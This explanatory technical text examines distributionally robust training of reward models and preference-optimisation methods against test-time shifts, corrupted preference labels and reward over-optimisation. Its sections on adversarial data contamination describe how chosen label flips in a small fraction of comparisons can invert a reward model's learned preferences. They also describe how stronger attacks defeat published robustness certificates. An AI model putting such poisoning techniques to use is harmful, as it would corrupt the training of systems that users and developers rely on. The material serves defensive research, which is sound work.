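A researcher who tries several radii on the test data and reports the best one will usually find some gain, even if the method has no effect. Mandal and colleagues report every radius, which allows a rough check. If a developer had chosen 0.2 because it gave the best reward model, PPO would have lost 0.7 points on HHH and 0.4 on MT-Bench, while DPO would have lost 0.2 on HHH and gained 1.4 on MT-Bench. The best radius for PPO was 0.1 on both benchmarks, but for DPO it was 0.8 on HHH and 0.4 on MT-Bench, so no single radius would have produced all the best results.

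### What a decisive test would compare

The baseline should be DPO or a reward model, with its regularisation (β, number of epochs, weight decay and label smoothing) tuned over as many trials as the robust method receives. Comparing policies at the same KL divergence from the reference model would also help, because a policy that has moved less may keep more of its original abilities. For a linear reward model with a type-1 ball and fixed labels, the two methods must tie, because norm-penalised training produces the same models as the robust method. They can differ only where the robust penalty takes another form, as it does with the type-2 distance or in a deep network.

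The researcher should fix the radius and the transport cost before seeing the test data. They could be estimated from a different shift of the same kind. For example, the researcher could set the radius using comparisons from users in one country, then test it on comparisons from users in several other countries.

The test should also include a shift optimised separately against each trained model, including the baseline, by searching the same ball for the distribution that raises that model's loss the most. A natural shift can't replace this step. In the earlier regression example, ERM had a lower loss than the robust estimate under random noise, but a higher loss under each model's own worst shift. Testing with random noise alone would have favoured ERM, even though the robust guarantee was correct.

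Each model needs several training runs and a large test set because the expected differences are small. If two models disagree on a tenth of the test comparisons, the test set needs about 4,000 comparisons for a one-point difference in accuracy to reach two standard errors, even ignoring variation between runs.

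## Does the guarantee hold when an adversary chooses the shift after training?

The guarantee holds if the adversary's distribution lies inside the Wasserstein ball. The worst-case risk is the highest expected loss over the ball, so no distribution inside it can give a higher one, even if the adversary knows the fitted parameters and the training data. The guarantee fails if the distribution lies outside the ball or if the developer has underestimated the worst-case risk.

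### An adversary who knows the model

In the min-max problem, the adversary chooses a distribution only after the developer has chosen θ, so the problem allows for an attacker who inspects the model first. An ordinary test set gives no protection against this attacker, because it estimates the loss on a distribution that someone fixed before looking at the model, and the attacker can pick a different one.

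In the earlier regression example with a radius of 0.5, the shift that harms ERM most raises the robust estimate's loss to 0.90. An adversary who sees the robust estimate and designs the shift against it can raise the loss to 0.93. This equals the worst-case risk, so the bound already covers such an adversary.

The guarantee is certain when the ball is centered on the training sample. If the developer instead measures the adversary's budget from the training distribution, the guarantee holds only with some probability. If a theorem gave a 95% probability for each shifted distribution separately, an attacker could search for a distribution on which the bound fails. The bound of Azizian and colleagues rules this out because it covers every distribution within the budget at once. *Provable Robust Overfitting Mitigation in Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Optimization* (2025) also adds a margin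 for sampling error to the adversary's budget, and its bound holds for all parameters at once.

### An adversary who exceeds the budget

Suppose the developer's radius is δ and the adversary moves the data by a larger distance s. If the loss changes by at most L for each unit of distance, then

worst-case risk at s ≤ worst-case risk at δ + L(s − δ)

This is because if every unit of mass stops a fraction δ/s of the way along its path, the resulting distribution lies in the original ball. The remaining distance averages at most s − δ, so covering it adds at most L(s − δ) to the loss. *Wasserstein distributional robustness of neural networks* (Bai, Jiang and colleagues, 2023) proves a version of this bound in which the extra distance is the sampling error. The argument needs points partway along each path, and text has none between two sentences. *Concave Certificates* (Chu, 2026) gives a bound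 that doesn't need them, the average loss plus Ls, which holds for every type of Wasserstein distance.

For a linear reward model with a type-1 ball and fixed labels, the two bounds are the same. Suppose ‖θ‖ = 2, the average loss is 0.4 and the radius is 0.1. The worst-case risk is then 0.60. If the adversary moves the data by 0.15, the bound rises to 0.70. A model that has learned nothing has a loss of 0.69, so exceeding the radius by 0.05 makes the bound useless. If the developer chose the radius only to cover sampling error, the radius shrinks as the dataset grows, and almost all of the adversary's shift falls beyond it.

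The dual problem often gives a better extension than L. Every multiplier λ yields an upper bound at every radius, so a λ calculated for one radius remains valid at another. Consider linear regression with ‖θ‖ = 1, a root mean squared residual of 1 and the type-2 distance. At a radius of 1, the best λ is 1 and the worst-case risk is 2. Doubling the radius raises δ² from 1 to 4, so the bound from the same λ rises by 3, to 5, while the true worst-case risk is 4.5. The bound based on L would be infinite because the slope of the squared loss is unbounded.

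Chu also proves that, for every type except type ∞, the worst-case risk is either finite at every positive radius or at none. A shift larger than the chosen radius therefore can't make a finite worst-case risk infinite.

For deep networks, a usable L is hard to find. The simplest method multiplies the maximum slopes of the layers, and *Lipschitz Thinking* (Brau, Piras and colleagues, 2026) calls it overly pessimistic. If each of 32 layers can double a distance, the product is about 4.3 billion. Attention layers, which are central to language models, have no finite maximum slope over unlimited inputs, because the input determines both the values the layer combines and their weights. Brau and colleagues know of no transformer certified at radii comparable to those of convolutional image models. Reward models and policies are usually transformers, so in practice a developer has no useful bound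 for shifts beyond the radius.

### A transport cost that does not match the attack

An attacker is constrained by effort, money and the risk of detection, not by the transport cost. The Wasserstein ball therefore contains the likely attacks only if attacks that take little effort and money and are unlikely to be detected also have a low transport cost.

Changed labels are the clearest example of a shift that the guarantee can miss. Bai and colleagues, who study attacks on image classifiers, assign an infinite transport cost to changing a label. Under that cost, flipping even one label in a million puts the new distribution outside every Wasserstein ball of finite radius, so the guarantee doesn't cover it. In preference data the labels record judgements, and a change in those judgements may be exactly the shift the developer is worried about.

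An adversary can reverse a judgement by exchanging the two responses, but only if it can move whole comparisons rather than just the prompts. Suppose that every comparison has a reward difference of 2 in favour of the preferred response, which gives a loss of 0.13, and the developer has proved that changes to the prompts can't raise the loss above 0.2. Users who reverse one judgement in ten still raise it to 0.33, because the proof doesn't cover reversed judgements.

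If the label cost is finite, the ball includes these reversals, but the bound then depends on the size of the rewards. Chu proves such a bound for classifiers whose outputs cannot exceed some limit M, and the same reasoning applies to a linear reward model whose reward differences never exceed M. If the label cost is κ, each unit of radius raises the average loss by at most the larger of ‖θ‖ and M/κ. With ‖θ‖ = 2, M = 2 and κ = 0.5, that limit is 4, so a radius of 0.1 raises the average loss by at most 0.4, compared with 0.2 when labels cannot flip.

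For text, the embedding distance can be too large or too small. Suppose an attacker appends the same sentence to every prompt, which moves the features by 3 units. A type-1 Wasserstein ball of radius 0.1 covers this change on at most one prompt in 30, even though appending a sentence takes the attacker almost no effort.

The opposite error, in which a small move reverses the meaning, causes harm during training. If inserting "not" into "Which foods should I eat during pregnancy?" moves the features by only 0.05, the adversary can easily reach the new prompt, and the bound on the loss holds. But every prompt in the ball keeps the original judgement, so robust training pushes the model to keep preferring an answer that is now wrong. A low worst-case risk is then a sign that the model ignores a difference that matters. Brau and colleagues make a similar point about certificates for classifiers,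 which prove that a prediction is stable, not that it is correct. If a model is confidently wrong about an input, it stays wrong throughout the certified region.

Distance between texts can also be measured by counting edits instead of comparing embeddings. Brau and colleagues describe a method for certifying text classifiers against a given number of edits to the input. Every point in the ball defined by that number is a text someone could write, and an edit is something an attacker actually does. But edit counts don't reliably reflect changes in meaning, since inserting "not" is a single edit and a harmless paraphrase may take twenty.

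### When the penalty understates the worst case

WDPO trains on the average loss plus a gradient penalty, not on the exact worst-case risk. The table compares the two for linear regression with half the squared error as the loss, the type-2 Wasserstein distance, a slope of 1 and residuals that all have size 1.

| Radius | Exact worst-case risk | Average loss plus penalty |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.605 | 0.6 |
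| 0.5 | 1.125 | 1.0 |
| 1 | 2.0 | 1.5 |
| 2 | 4.5 | 2.5 |

At a radius of 2, the adversary moves every example by two units and raises every residual from 1 to 3, which gives a loss of 4.5. The penalty is calculated as if the loss kept rising at its initial rate of 1 per unit, but that rate reaches 3 by the end of the move.

The error has the same direction for every loss that is convex in the data, provided that the adversary can move the data freely. A convex loss rises at least as fast as its initial slope predicts, so the penalised loss never exceeds the true worst-case risk. The logistic loss of a linear reward model is one example. Suppose that ‖θ‖ = 1, every reward difference is 2 and the radius is again 2. The penalised loss is then 0.37, which is better than chance, but the adversary can reduce every reward difference to zero and raise the loss to 0.69, which is no better than chance.

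Bai and colleagues used the first-order formula to estimate a lower bound on the accuracy of neural network image classifiers under attack. The estimate was reliable for small attacks. But when the attacker could change each colour value by up to 8 out of 255, a common benchmark setting, the estimated bound for some networks was higher than their accuracy under a real attack.

### When the search misses the worst distribution

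Adversarial training searches for the worst case instead of using the first-order formula, but an incomplete search also understates it. Tests against known attacks have the same weakness. As Brau and colleagues point out, researchers have repeatedly defeated published defences with stronger or better-tuned attacks.

Bai and colleagues show how much an attacker's search can matter. They attacked leading networks from RobustBench, a public collection of attack-resistant image classifiers, on CIFAR-10, a dataset of small colour pictures in ten classes. The attacker had a type-2 budget, which it could divide unevenly between pictures. The networks' average accuracy was 79% under a standard attack objective and 45% under a modified one with the same budget. The standard objective kept rewarding changes to pictures that the network already misclassified, while the modified one left that budget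 available for other pictures.

A developer who had only the first search would have thought these networks quite robust. But AutoAttack, a standard set of attacks with the same size limit on the change to each picture, left an accuracy of 58%. The type-2 ball contains everything AutoAttack can produce within that limit, so 79% could not have been the worst case.

Certified methods calculate a bound that no attack can break. If the maximum slope of a classifier's scores is known, the top class's lead over the runner-up gives a distance within which the prediction cannot change. Without a known maximum slope, a large lead is little evidence that the prediction is stable. In an example from Brau and colleagues, a standard network's lead falls from 10.2 to zero when the picture changes by a distance of about 0.07. A network with a limited slope kept its prediction up to a certified distance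 of about 0.24. By analogy, a reward model that scores one response 10 points above another may still reverse its preference after a small change to the text.

The highest accuracy under attack that Brau and colleagues report for CIFAR-10 is 74%, from a model trained on 300 million generated images. That model has no certificate, so a better attack could still lower the figure.

Another approach, randomised smoothing, works with any architecture, which matters for transformers. It adds random noise to the input many times and combines the predictions. The combined prediction changes slowly as the input changes, even if the underlying model's predictions change abruptly. Most smoothing certificates apply to one input at a time, but *Certifying Model Accuracy under Distribution Shifts* (2022) uses random transformations to certify accuracy over a whole Wasserstein ball, without requiring a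 limit on the model's slope. Smoothing takes a lot of compute because each prediction needs many model evaluations, and its guarantees hold only with a chosen probability.

Certificates can also be wrong. Brau and colleagues describe a method that certified a model as robust on 98.42% of MNIST test digits, although researchers found successful attacks within the certified distance. A common cause is a numerical method that approaches a layer's steepest slope from below. If it stops early at 1.0 when the true slope is 1.2, the certified distance is 20% too large.

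### Average and per-example budgets

A type-1 or type-2 ball limits the average move over the population, while a type-∞ ball limits the move of every example. Suppose a model answers every question correctly, but each answer becomes wrong once the question moves by 0.5. With a type-∞ radius of 0.1, the adversary cannot make any answer wrong. With a type-2 radius of 0.1, it can make 4% of the answers wrong by moving only those questions by 0.5. With a type-1 radius of 0.1, it can make 20% wrong.

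Every attack that respects a per-example limit also respects an average limit of the same size, so a certificate for an average budget also covers the per-example attacker, but not the reverse. Bai, He and colleagues (2025), in *Wasserstein Distributional Adversarial Training for Deep Neural Networks*, measured the difference on five networks already trained to resist per-example attacks. Accuracy was 57% to 71% under a per-example attack and 43% to 53% under an average-budget attack of the same size. Up to 20 more epochs of training against the average-budget attack raised accuracy under that attack by 1 to 10 points, but reduced accuracy on unaltered pictures by 1 to 4 points and made three of the networks slightly weaker against per-example attacks.

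The right budget depends on what limits the attacker. A per-example budget suits an attacker who can alter every input but must keep each change small, for instance to get past a filter, while an average budget suits one who controls only a small share of the inputs. If an attacker writes 1% of the prompts and moves each by 5 units, the type-1 distance is 0.05 and the type-2 distance is 0.5.

Many attackers on language models have neither limit, because they write the whole prompt. Chen, Berrett and colleagues (2026), in *Bulk-Calibrated Credal Ambiguity Sets*, analyse a shift in which a share ε of the test data can be anything at all. The worst-case risk is then

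(1 − ε) × average loss + ε × highest possible loss

The worst-case expected loss is infinite if the loss has no upper bound. Chen and colleagues keep it finite by confining the arbitrary share of the data to a region that holds most of the ordinary data, but a real attacker can write prompts outside that region.

For a linear reward model with feature differences no longer than 1 and ‖θ‖ = 2, the highest possible loss is 2.13. If the average loss is 0.4 and the attacker controls 1% of the comparisons, the worst-case average loss is only 0.417, even though the model may get all of the attacker's comparisons wrong. A bound on the average loss is useful to a developer who cares about quality across all users, but the developer needs a guarantee for each input when an attacker needs only one harmful answer.

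## What happens when the adversary corrupts the training data?

The out-of-sample guarantee can fail because the Wasserstein ball is centred on a corrupted sample. Training against the worst distribution in that ball can give false examples more influence than ERM does. Other methods are designed to undo the corruption, but they require an assumption about what clean data look like.

### Pessimism and optimism

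Blanchet and colleagues trace the contrast between the pessimistic min-max problem and classical robust statistics to who moves first. With contamination, the adversary has already moved when the analyst sees the data, so the analyst can be optimistic and solve a min-min problem:

min over θ of min over Q in R of E_Q[ℓ(θ; z)]

Here R is a set of distributions that the clean data might plausibly have had.

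Suppose a sample contains nine zeros and one 10, and an analyst wants to estimate the mean with squared loss. ERM returns 1. If an adversary can move up to a tenth of the total weight between the sample points, it doubles the weight on the 10, and the min-max estimate is 2. The min-min approach moves the same amount of weight in the other direction, which leaves no weight on the 10 and gives an estimate of 0.

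If the 10 is a typing error, the min-max estimate is the worst of the three. But the 10 could also be a real value from a small group of users whose share will double after training. In that case 2 is exactly right, and the min-min estimate gives the group no weight.

Chan, Van Parys and Bennouna (2024), in *From Distributional Robustness to Robust Statistics*, trace this conflict to how little distributionally robust methods usually assume about the clean distribution. If it can be any distribution, the analyst can't rule out that the 10 is genuine. But if it must be, say, normal with an unknown mean and a variance of 1, it can't have 10% of its mass at one distant point, so the analyst can drop distributions that do from the set. Chan and colleagues prove that, for a class of one-dimensional families that includes this one, the remaining set is never wider than a confidence interval built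 on Peter Huber's classical robust estimator.

A min-min method can also use a transport ball, but the usual transport costs suit it badly. If the cost is squared distance, moving one point by 100 units costs 10,000, while moving 100 points by one unit each costs 100. The method therefore tends to improve the fit by nudging every point, including the clean ones. *Automatic Outlier Rectification via Optimal Transport* (Blanchet, Li and colleagues, 2024) instead uses a concave cost, such as the square root of the distance. The single long move then costs 10 and the hundred short ones still cost 100, so the method moves a few distant points a long way and leaves the rest where they are. In the paper's illustration, the fitted line matched the clean data with the concave cost, but not with the squared cost at any budget.

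### Why a few points can defeat the ball

In Huber's 1964 model, the training data come from (1 − ε)P* + εH, where H can be any distribution. The adversary adds false examples but can't choose which genuine ones to remove. In the strong contamination model, the adversary inspects the clean sample first and then replaces up to a fraction ε of it with arbitrary examples. An estimator's breakdown point is the smallest fraction of corrupted data that can make the estimate arbitrarily bad. The sample mean of n examples has a breakdown point of 1/n, because corrupting a single example is enough.

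The Wasserstein distance is an average, so a few distant points can make it large. If an adversary replaces 1% of the examples with points 100 units away, the corrupted sample is at a type-1 distance of about 1 from the clean one, and a type-2 distance of about 10. With points 10,000 units away, the distances are about 100 and 1,000. The adversary chooses how far away to put the points, so no radius fixed in advance is sure to keep the clean distribution inside the ball.

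Linear reward models with bounded features are less vulnerable. If no feature difference is longer than 1, replacing a comparison or flipping its label moves its signed feature difference by at most 2. Corrupting 1% of the comparisons then moves the sample by a type-1 Wasserstein distance of at most 0.02. A ball of that radius around the corrupted sample still contains the clean sample, so the worst-case risk is still an upper bound on the clean loss. This holds only if the ball allows whole comparisons to change, not just prompts. But the norm penalty shrinks θ whatever the adversary did, so it doesn't move the estimate back towards the one from clean data.

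### Outlier-robust Wasserstein DRO

Nietert, Goldfeld and Shafiee (2023), in *Outlier-Robust Wasserstein DRO*, allow for small perturbations of every example and arbitrary corruption of a few. Their modified distance ignores the fraction ε of the mass that would cost most to move:

W^ε(P, Q) = min of W(P′, Q) over all P′ within total variation ε of P

If 99 of 100 points agree exactly and the last is 1,000 units away, the ordinary type-1 distance is 10, but the modified distance with ε = 0.01 is zero.

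A ball under this distance can contain the clean distribution however far away the outliers are. By itself, though, it is much too large. The imaginary adversary can also put a fraction ε of the mass anywhere, which makes the worst-case risk infinite when the loss is unbounded. Nietert and colleagues therefore keep only the distributions that belong to a class G, such as those with a variance of at most 1 in every direction. The training problem becomes

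min over θ of max over Q in G with W^ε(sample, Q) ≤ ρ of E_Q[ℓ(θ; z)]

This is still pessimistic because the method accounts for every clean distribution in G that could have led to the sample, without identifying which examples are false.

For the type-1 distance, let L be the steepest slope of the loss at the best parameters. The excess loss on the clean distribution is then at most

L × [2ρ/(1 − ε) + 2τ(2ε)]

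where τ(2ε), the resilience of G, is the furthest that a distribution in G can move when someone deletes a fraction 2ε of its mass and rescales the rest. If G limits the variance to 1 in every direction, the bound is of order L(ρ + √(mε)), where m is the dimension of the data. Nietert and colleagues prove that for some families of losses no method can do better. With tails as light as those of a normal distribution, √(mε) improves to roughly ε√m. With 100 dimensions and 1% contamination, the two terms are 1 and 0.1, before constants.

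For a linear reward model, the bound can be independent of the dimension m. If the best model's loss depends on only k linear combinations of the data, k replaces m in the bound, and a linear reward model has k = 1 because its loss depends only on the number θ·d. However, the radius ρ must also cover the distance between the clean sample and the distribution it was drawn from, which in general shrinks only like n^(−1/m). Nietert and colleagues show that the smaller radius from Gao's theorem also works for one version of their problem, under conditions similar to Gao's.

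If the features are bounded, ordinary training (ERM) already has a comparable limit on the harm from corruption. Suppose ‖θ‖ is at most 2 and no feature difference is longer than 1. The loss on a comparison is then between 0.13 and 2.13. Corrupting a fraction ε of the comparisons therefore changes any model's average loss by at most 2ε and raises ERM's excess loss by at most 4ε, or 0.04 for 1% contamination. The outlier-robust method is more useful when the features are unbounded.

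To make the problem computable, Nietert and colleagues first find a rough centre of the data with a trimmed mean, which discards the extreme values of each feature. They then replace G with a limit on the average squared distance from that centre. The dual of this version contains the conditional value at risk, which here is the average of the largest 1 − ε fraction of losses. Minimising this average seems strange when the largest losses may come from false examples.

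The method still works almost entirely because of what the analyst knows about the clean data, as the sample of nine zeros and one 10 shows. With ε = 0.1 and ρ = 0, the adversary can delete one of the zeros, which raises the weight on the 10 from 1/10 to 1/9. Without a moment condition, the estimate is then 1.11, which is worse than ERM. If the average squared distance from the trimmed centre, 0, can be at most 1, the 10 can have no more than 1% of the weight, and the estimate is 0.1. If the limit is 9, the estimate is 0.9.

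In their main regression experiment, Nietert and colleagues corrupted 10% of the training examples. Under this corruption, ordinary Wasserstein training becomes arbitrarily bad as the outliers grow. Over 20 runs with samples of 10 to 100, their method had low excess loss as long as the assumed ε was at least as large as the true one. To match their bounds in practice, an analyst has to know the size of the small perturbations, and either ε or the spread of the clean data, up to constant factors.

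### Cleaning the average before guarding against shift

Li, Diakonikolas and Diakonikolas (2025), in *Distributionally Robust Optimization with Adversarial Data Contamination*, treat corruption and later shift as separate problems. An adversary replaces a fraction ε of the clean sample, and the distribution at deployment may differ from the clean training distribution by a type-1 Wasserstein distance of up to ρ. They aim to minimise the worst-case risk over all distributions within ρ of the clean one, using only the corrupted sample.

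The analysis assumes a convex loss whose slope with respect to the model's score is at most ζ. It also assumes that the features have variance at most σ² in every direction and that the later shift can't change labels. Logistic regression and linear reward models both qualify. The worst-case risk is then the average loss on clean data plus the usual norm penalty, here ρζ‖θ‖. Corrupted data can't affect the penalty, so only the estimate of the average loss needs to be corrected for corruption.

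The algorithm repeatedly computes a weighted average of the feature vectors, using a robust average in place of the ordinary one. To compute the robust average, it finds the direction in which the vectors vary most, reduces the weight of those furthest out in that direction, and repeats until it has removed about 2ε of the total weight.

An example with 100 independent standard normal features shows why direction matters. Suppose that 10% of the points are false and all lie at one spot, 10 units from the true mean. Most genuine points are also about 10 units from the true mean, so distance alone does not reveal the false ones. But the variance in the direction of the false points is about 10, compared with about 1 in every other direction, and the filter detects this difference.

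The algorithm runs in polynomial time, and its worst-case risk exceeds the lowest attainable by an amount of order

σ ζ ‖θ*‖ √ε

where θ* is the best robust solution on clean data. The factor √ε is 0.1 for 1% contamination and 0.2 for 4%, and more data don't reduce it. The dimension affects only the number of examples, which must be of order m/ε. For 4,096 features and 1% contamination, that is about 410,000 comparisons, before constants and logarithmic factors.

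Li and colleagues argue that the outlier-robust ball of Nietert and colleagues is better suited to outliers in the test data than in the training data. They object that its error bound grows with the dimension. They show that its worst-case risk is infinite when estimating a mean with squared loss and a type-1 ball. They also show that when ρ = 0, the objective becomes a form of conditional value at risk, which emphasises large losses.

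The last two objections leave out the class G, which Nietert and colleagues include in the problem's definition. A limit on the variance keeps the squared loss finite and, as in the example of the ten numbers, can stop an outlier from dominating. The objections do apply if the developer knows too little about the clean data to set a useful limit. The dimension matters less for a linear reward model, where k = 1, although it still affects the sampling error. Nietert and colleagues bound the loss on the clean distribution, while Li and colleagues bound the worst-case loss after a further shift.

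DORO, which Zhai and colleagues proposed in 2021, is the counterpart for methods that reweight examples. In theory, it selects the fraction 1 − ε of the training data with the lowest worst-case risk under reweighting. In practice, each step discards the examples with the highest losses in a batch and applies a reweighting method to the rest. Li and colleagues point out that nobody has proved that this algorithm finds the solution, and they show how it can fail in the example of the normal features. The false points pull the sample mean one unit towards themselves. An algorithm that starts at this mean is only 9 units from the false points but about 10 units from most genuine points, so it discards genuine points and keeps the false ones.

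### Random flips in preference labels

These methods flag unusual examples, but a false preference label rarely stands out. If 73% of annotators prefer one response, 27% of the honest labels already look like flips. When labels flip at random, however, a developer can correct for the flips on average without identifying which labels were flipped.

Ray Chowdhury, Kini and Natarajan (2024) do this in *Provably Robust DPO*. They assume that every label flips independently with a known probability ε below one half. With φ(M) as the DPO loss at margin M, their loss is

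[(1 − ε) φ(M) − ε φ(−M)] / (1 − 2ε) = φ(M) − εM/(1 − 2ε)

The corrected loss, averaged over the random flips, equals the DPO loss on the clean labels. The correction subtracts a multiple of any positive margin from the loss, whereas TPO adds one. For log-linear policies and data with good coverage, the gap to the best policy is provably of order √(m/n)/(1 − 2ε). Matching the accuracy of clean labels therefore takes about 1.6 times as many comparisons when 10% of the labels are flipped, and 25 times as many when 40% are. In experiments on film-review sentiment and on dialogues about helpfulness and harmlessness, the corrected method was more robust to noisy labels than DPO.

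The corrected loss on a single comparison has no minimum, because it keeps falling as the margin grows. If a language model can fit every comparison separately, training would increase all the margins without limit, so the developer still has to stop training early or regularise.

Dr. DPO, from *Towards Robust Alignment of Language Models* (Wu, Xie and colleagues, 2025), does not need the flip rate. It minimises

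−β′ log( average of exp(−ℓᵢ/β′) )

which gives comparison i a weight proportional to exp(−ℓᵢ/β′). Wu and colleagues present it as distributionally robust, but it is a min-min method, since the formula equals the lowest value of E_Q[ℓ] + β′ KL(Q‖sample) over all Q. For three comparisons with margins of 2, 0 and −2 and β′ = 1, the weights are 59%, 33% and 8%, whereas KLDPO gives the third comparison the most weight.

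In *Robust Reinforcement Learning from Corrupted Human Feedback* (2024), Bukharin, Hong and colleagues treat false labels as rare outliers. Their reward model can add an offset to the reward difference of any comparison, with a penalty of λ per unit. The best offset caps the slope of the loss at λ, which limits the influence of a label that the reward model strongly contradicts. They prove that the method recovers the true reward if the number of false labels grows more slowly than the dataset, for example from 100 in 10,000 to 1,000 in a million. A constant 1% of false labels does not meet this condition. In their experiments on robot control and text generation, the method produced more robust rewards under several kinds of label corruption.

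Suppose 73.1% of honest annotators would rank a pair of responses the same way, which corresponds to a true margin of 1. Randomly flipping 10% of the labels reduces the observed share to 68.5%. The table gives the margin each method converges to with many labels for the pair and a model flexible enough to fit it.

| Method | Margin after 10% random flips | Margin with clean labels |
|---|---|---|
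| DPO | 0.78 | 1.00 |
| TPO, ρ = 0.1 | 0.47 | 0.65 |
| KLDPO, τ = 1 | 0.39 | 0.50 |
| Provably robust DPO, ε = 0.1 | 1.00 | 1.32 |
| Dr. DPO, β′ = 2 | 1.55 | 2.00 |
| Offsets, λ = 0.5 | 1.21 | 1.49 |

Random flips shrink the margin. TPO and KLDPO shrink it further, while the methods designed for corrupted labels enlarge it. With β′ = 2, Dr. DPO doubles every DPO margin, and with β′ at 1 or below it increases the margin without limit for any majority. If the developer is wrong about the flips, the correction treats honest disagreement as error and makes the model overconfident, as the last column shows.

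### Chosen flips

Flipping labels chosen by an adversary can do much more damage than flipping the same number at random. Suppose that in 100 of 10,000 comparisons, the two options differ only in one rare feature, whose true weight is 1, so about 73 of the 100 labels favour it. If the adversary flips 46 of those 73, which is less than half a percent of the dataset's labels, only 27 still favour the feature, and its estimated weight changes from 1 to −1. Random flips at the same overall rate would lower the weight only to 0.99.

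The correction for random flips doesn't help here. With the flip rate set to 0.46%, it changes the estimate from −1 to −1.01, slightly further from the truth. The attack also raises the average loss on clean data by only about 0.005. A bound on average loss can therefore hold even though the reward model now penalises something that users want.

No estimator can correct this from the comparisons alone, because a population that honestly dislikes the feature would produce the same labels. Statisticians use this kind of ambiguity to prove lower bounds on error. Blanchet and colleagues describe a general result in which the best attainable error is the larger of the error without contamination and the greatest difference between parameters that contamination can make indistinguishable. If an adversary may have altered 5% of the labels on a feature and 68.1% of the labels favour it, the honest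 share could be between 63.1% and 73.1%. The true weight is then between 0.54 and 1.00, and more data from the same source won't narrow the range.

Mandal, Nika and colleagues (2024) build this uncertainty into training in *Corruption Robust Offline Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback*. Their adversary corrupts a fraction ε of the comparisons by flipping labels or altering the features of the responses. They fit a reward model and a set of other rewards that the corrupted data can't rule out, then choose a policy that does well under the least favourable reward in the set. Their guarantees are stronger when the clean data cover the relevant behaviour well. In the example above, only 1% of the comparisons are informative about the rare feature, so an adversary who corrupts 1% of the data could replace all of those comparisons.

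A developer can do better with labels the adversary couldn't alter. If trusted annotators judged the same 100 comparisons again, about 73 of their labels would favour the feature instead of 27. The standard error is between 4 and 5 labels, so the attack would be obvious.

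## What if the trained model's own optimisation creates the shift?

The guarantee still holds if the comparisons between the policy's responses stay inside the Wasserstein ball, even though those responses depend on the fitted reward model. A limit on the KL divergence from the reference model can keep them inside the ball, but the radius has to grow with the amount of optimisation the developer allows. The guarantee covers only the reward model's average loss on comparisons, and a policy can lose a lot of true reward while that loss stays low.

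### How optimisation finds errors

Policy training raises the probability of the highest-scoring responses. A response is more likely to have a very high score if the reward model overrates it, so training favours overrated responses even when the reward model's errors average to zero over the reference model's output.

Suppose that the true reward and the reward model's error are independent, each with mean 0 and variance 1. If a developer generates 16 responses and keeps the one with the highest score, its score averages 2.5, but its true reward averages only 1.25. This is still better than a typical response, whose true reward averages 0.

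The outcome can be worse if the errors grow as the policy moves away from the annotated responses. In 2023, Leo Gao, John Schulman and Jacob Hilton trained policies on a proxy reward model and scored them with a "gold" reward that stood in for human preferences. According to the summary in *Information Theoretic Guarantees For Policy Alignment In Large Language Models* (Mroueh, 2024), the proxy reward rose roughly with the square root of the KL divergence, while the gold reward eventually fell. Researchers call this reward over-optimisation.

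Mroueh proves that if scores under the reference model have tails no heavier than those of a normal distribution with standard deviation σ, no policy at a KL divergence of k from that model can raise the average score by more than σ√(2k). If the reward model's overestimate grows by δ for each unit of KL divergence, and policies trained on the true and proxy rewards end up about equally far from the reference model, then the true gain is at most roughly σ√(2k) − δk. With σ = 1 and δ = 0.25, this bound peaks at 2 when k = 8 and returns to zero at k = 32.

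### Distributions that move with the parameters

Performative prediction is the study of models whose deployment changes the data they are used on. *Distributionally Robust Performative Optimization* (2024) credits Perdomo and colleagues with founding the field. P(θ) denotes the distribution that results from deploying a model with parameters θ. For a reward model, this is the distribution of comparisons between responses from the policy trained on its scores. The robust estimators in earlier sections use a ball centred on one fixed sample, but here each θ has its own distribution.

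This gives the developer two possible targets. A performative optimum has the lowest expected loss when each model is evaluated on the distribution it produces. A performatively stable point is a θ that no other parameters would beat on the distribution P(θ), so retraining on the new data would not change it. The two can differ because retraining fits the latest data without accounting for how the next model will change them.

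Wang, Wang and Johansson (2026), in *Wasserstein Robust Performative Prediction via Lagrangian Relaxation*, put a Wasserstein ball around the sample from P(θ), with a radius that may also depend on θ. Their algorithm deploys a model, collects new data, trains against the worst case in the new ball and repeats. They prove that it converges to a unique stable point if the loss curves upward strongly enough in θ, P(θ) changes slowly enough with θ, and the transport penalty is high, which makes the radius small. They measure how fast P(θ) changes by its sensitivity, the largest Wasserstein distance it moves per unit change in θ.

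Preference training may not meet these conditions. For a linear reward model with feature vectors of length at most 1, the features of the best policy's responses can have a sensitivity of up to 1/β, or 10 when β = 0.1. The logistic loss is also nearly flat where the model is confident, so the developer would have to add a penalty on θ to get enough curvature.

Even when the algorithm converges, the stable point can lie some way from the optimum, and further retraining cannot close the gap. Wang and colleagues bound the distance by twice the sensitivity times the slope of the robust loss, divided by its curvature.

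They tested the method in a credit-scoring simulation in which applicants could change three of their features in response to the classifier. ERM had the highest accuracy after deployment when applicants did not respond, but robust training beat it at every sensitivity tested when applicants did. They had also perturbed the training data, so some of the gain may come from protection against that perturbation.

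Accuracy after deployment even improved as applicants responded more strongly. Wang and colleagues explain that the robust classifier pushed applicants into patterns that were easier to separate. Easier separation would be a poor goal for a reward model. Its loss would be low if its policy wrote one excellent and one terrible response to every prompt, because such pairs are easy to rank.

A developer who aims for the optimum instead has to predict P(θ) for models that nobody has deployed. *Distributionally Robust Performative Prediction* (Xue and Sun, 2024) gives a method that protects against errors in that prediction, with guarantees that hold when the assumed map from model to distribution is wrong. A reward-model developer knows part of the map, since the best policy under the KL penalty has an exact formula. The developer doesn't know how annotators would judge the new responses, or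 how close training will come to that policy.

### From a KL limit to a Wasserstein radius

A fixed ball can still be enough if the developer limits how far the policy moves. The shift can depend on θ, as it can with an outside attacker, provided it stays within the radius.

Suppose the KL divergence from the reference model is at most k, measured in nats, the unit for natural logarithms. Let f be any function of a response that changes by at most 1 per unit of distance, and suppose that, for every t > 0,

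E_ref[exp(t(f − E_ref f))] ≤ exp(s²t²/2)

This means that f has tails no heavier than those of a normal distribution with standard deviation s. A standard formula for the KL divergence then gives

t(E_π f − E_ref f) ≤ k + s²t²/2

Dividing by t and setting t = √(2k)/s gives the smallest upper bound, s√(2k). The type-1 Wasserstein distance is the largest difference E_π f − E_ref f over all such functions, so

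W(π, π_ref) ≤ √(2s²k)

Gozlan and Léonard (2010) confirm this result in *Transport Inequalities. A Survey*, where they prove that the transport inequality W² ≤ C × KL is equivalent to the tail condition, with C = 2s². Bounded features always satisfy that condition for some s.

The bound is exact when a normal distribution shifts without changing shape. KL-penalised training produces such a shift if the reference model's features are normal with equal variance in every direction and the reward is linear in those features. In that case, a ball with a smaller radius would not contain the policy.

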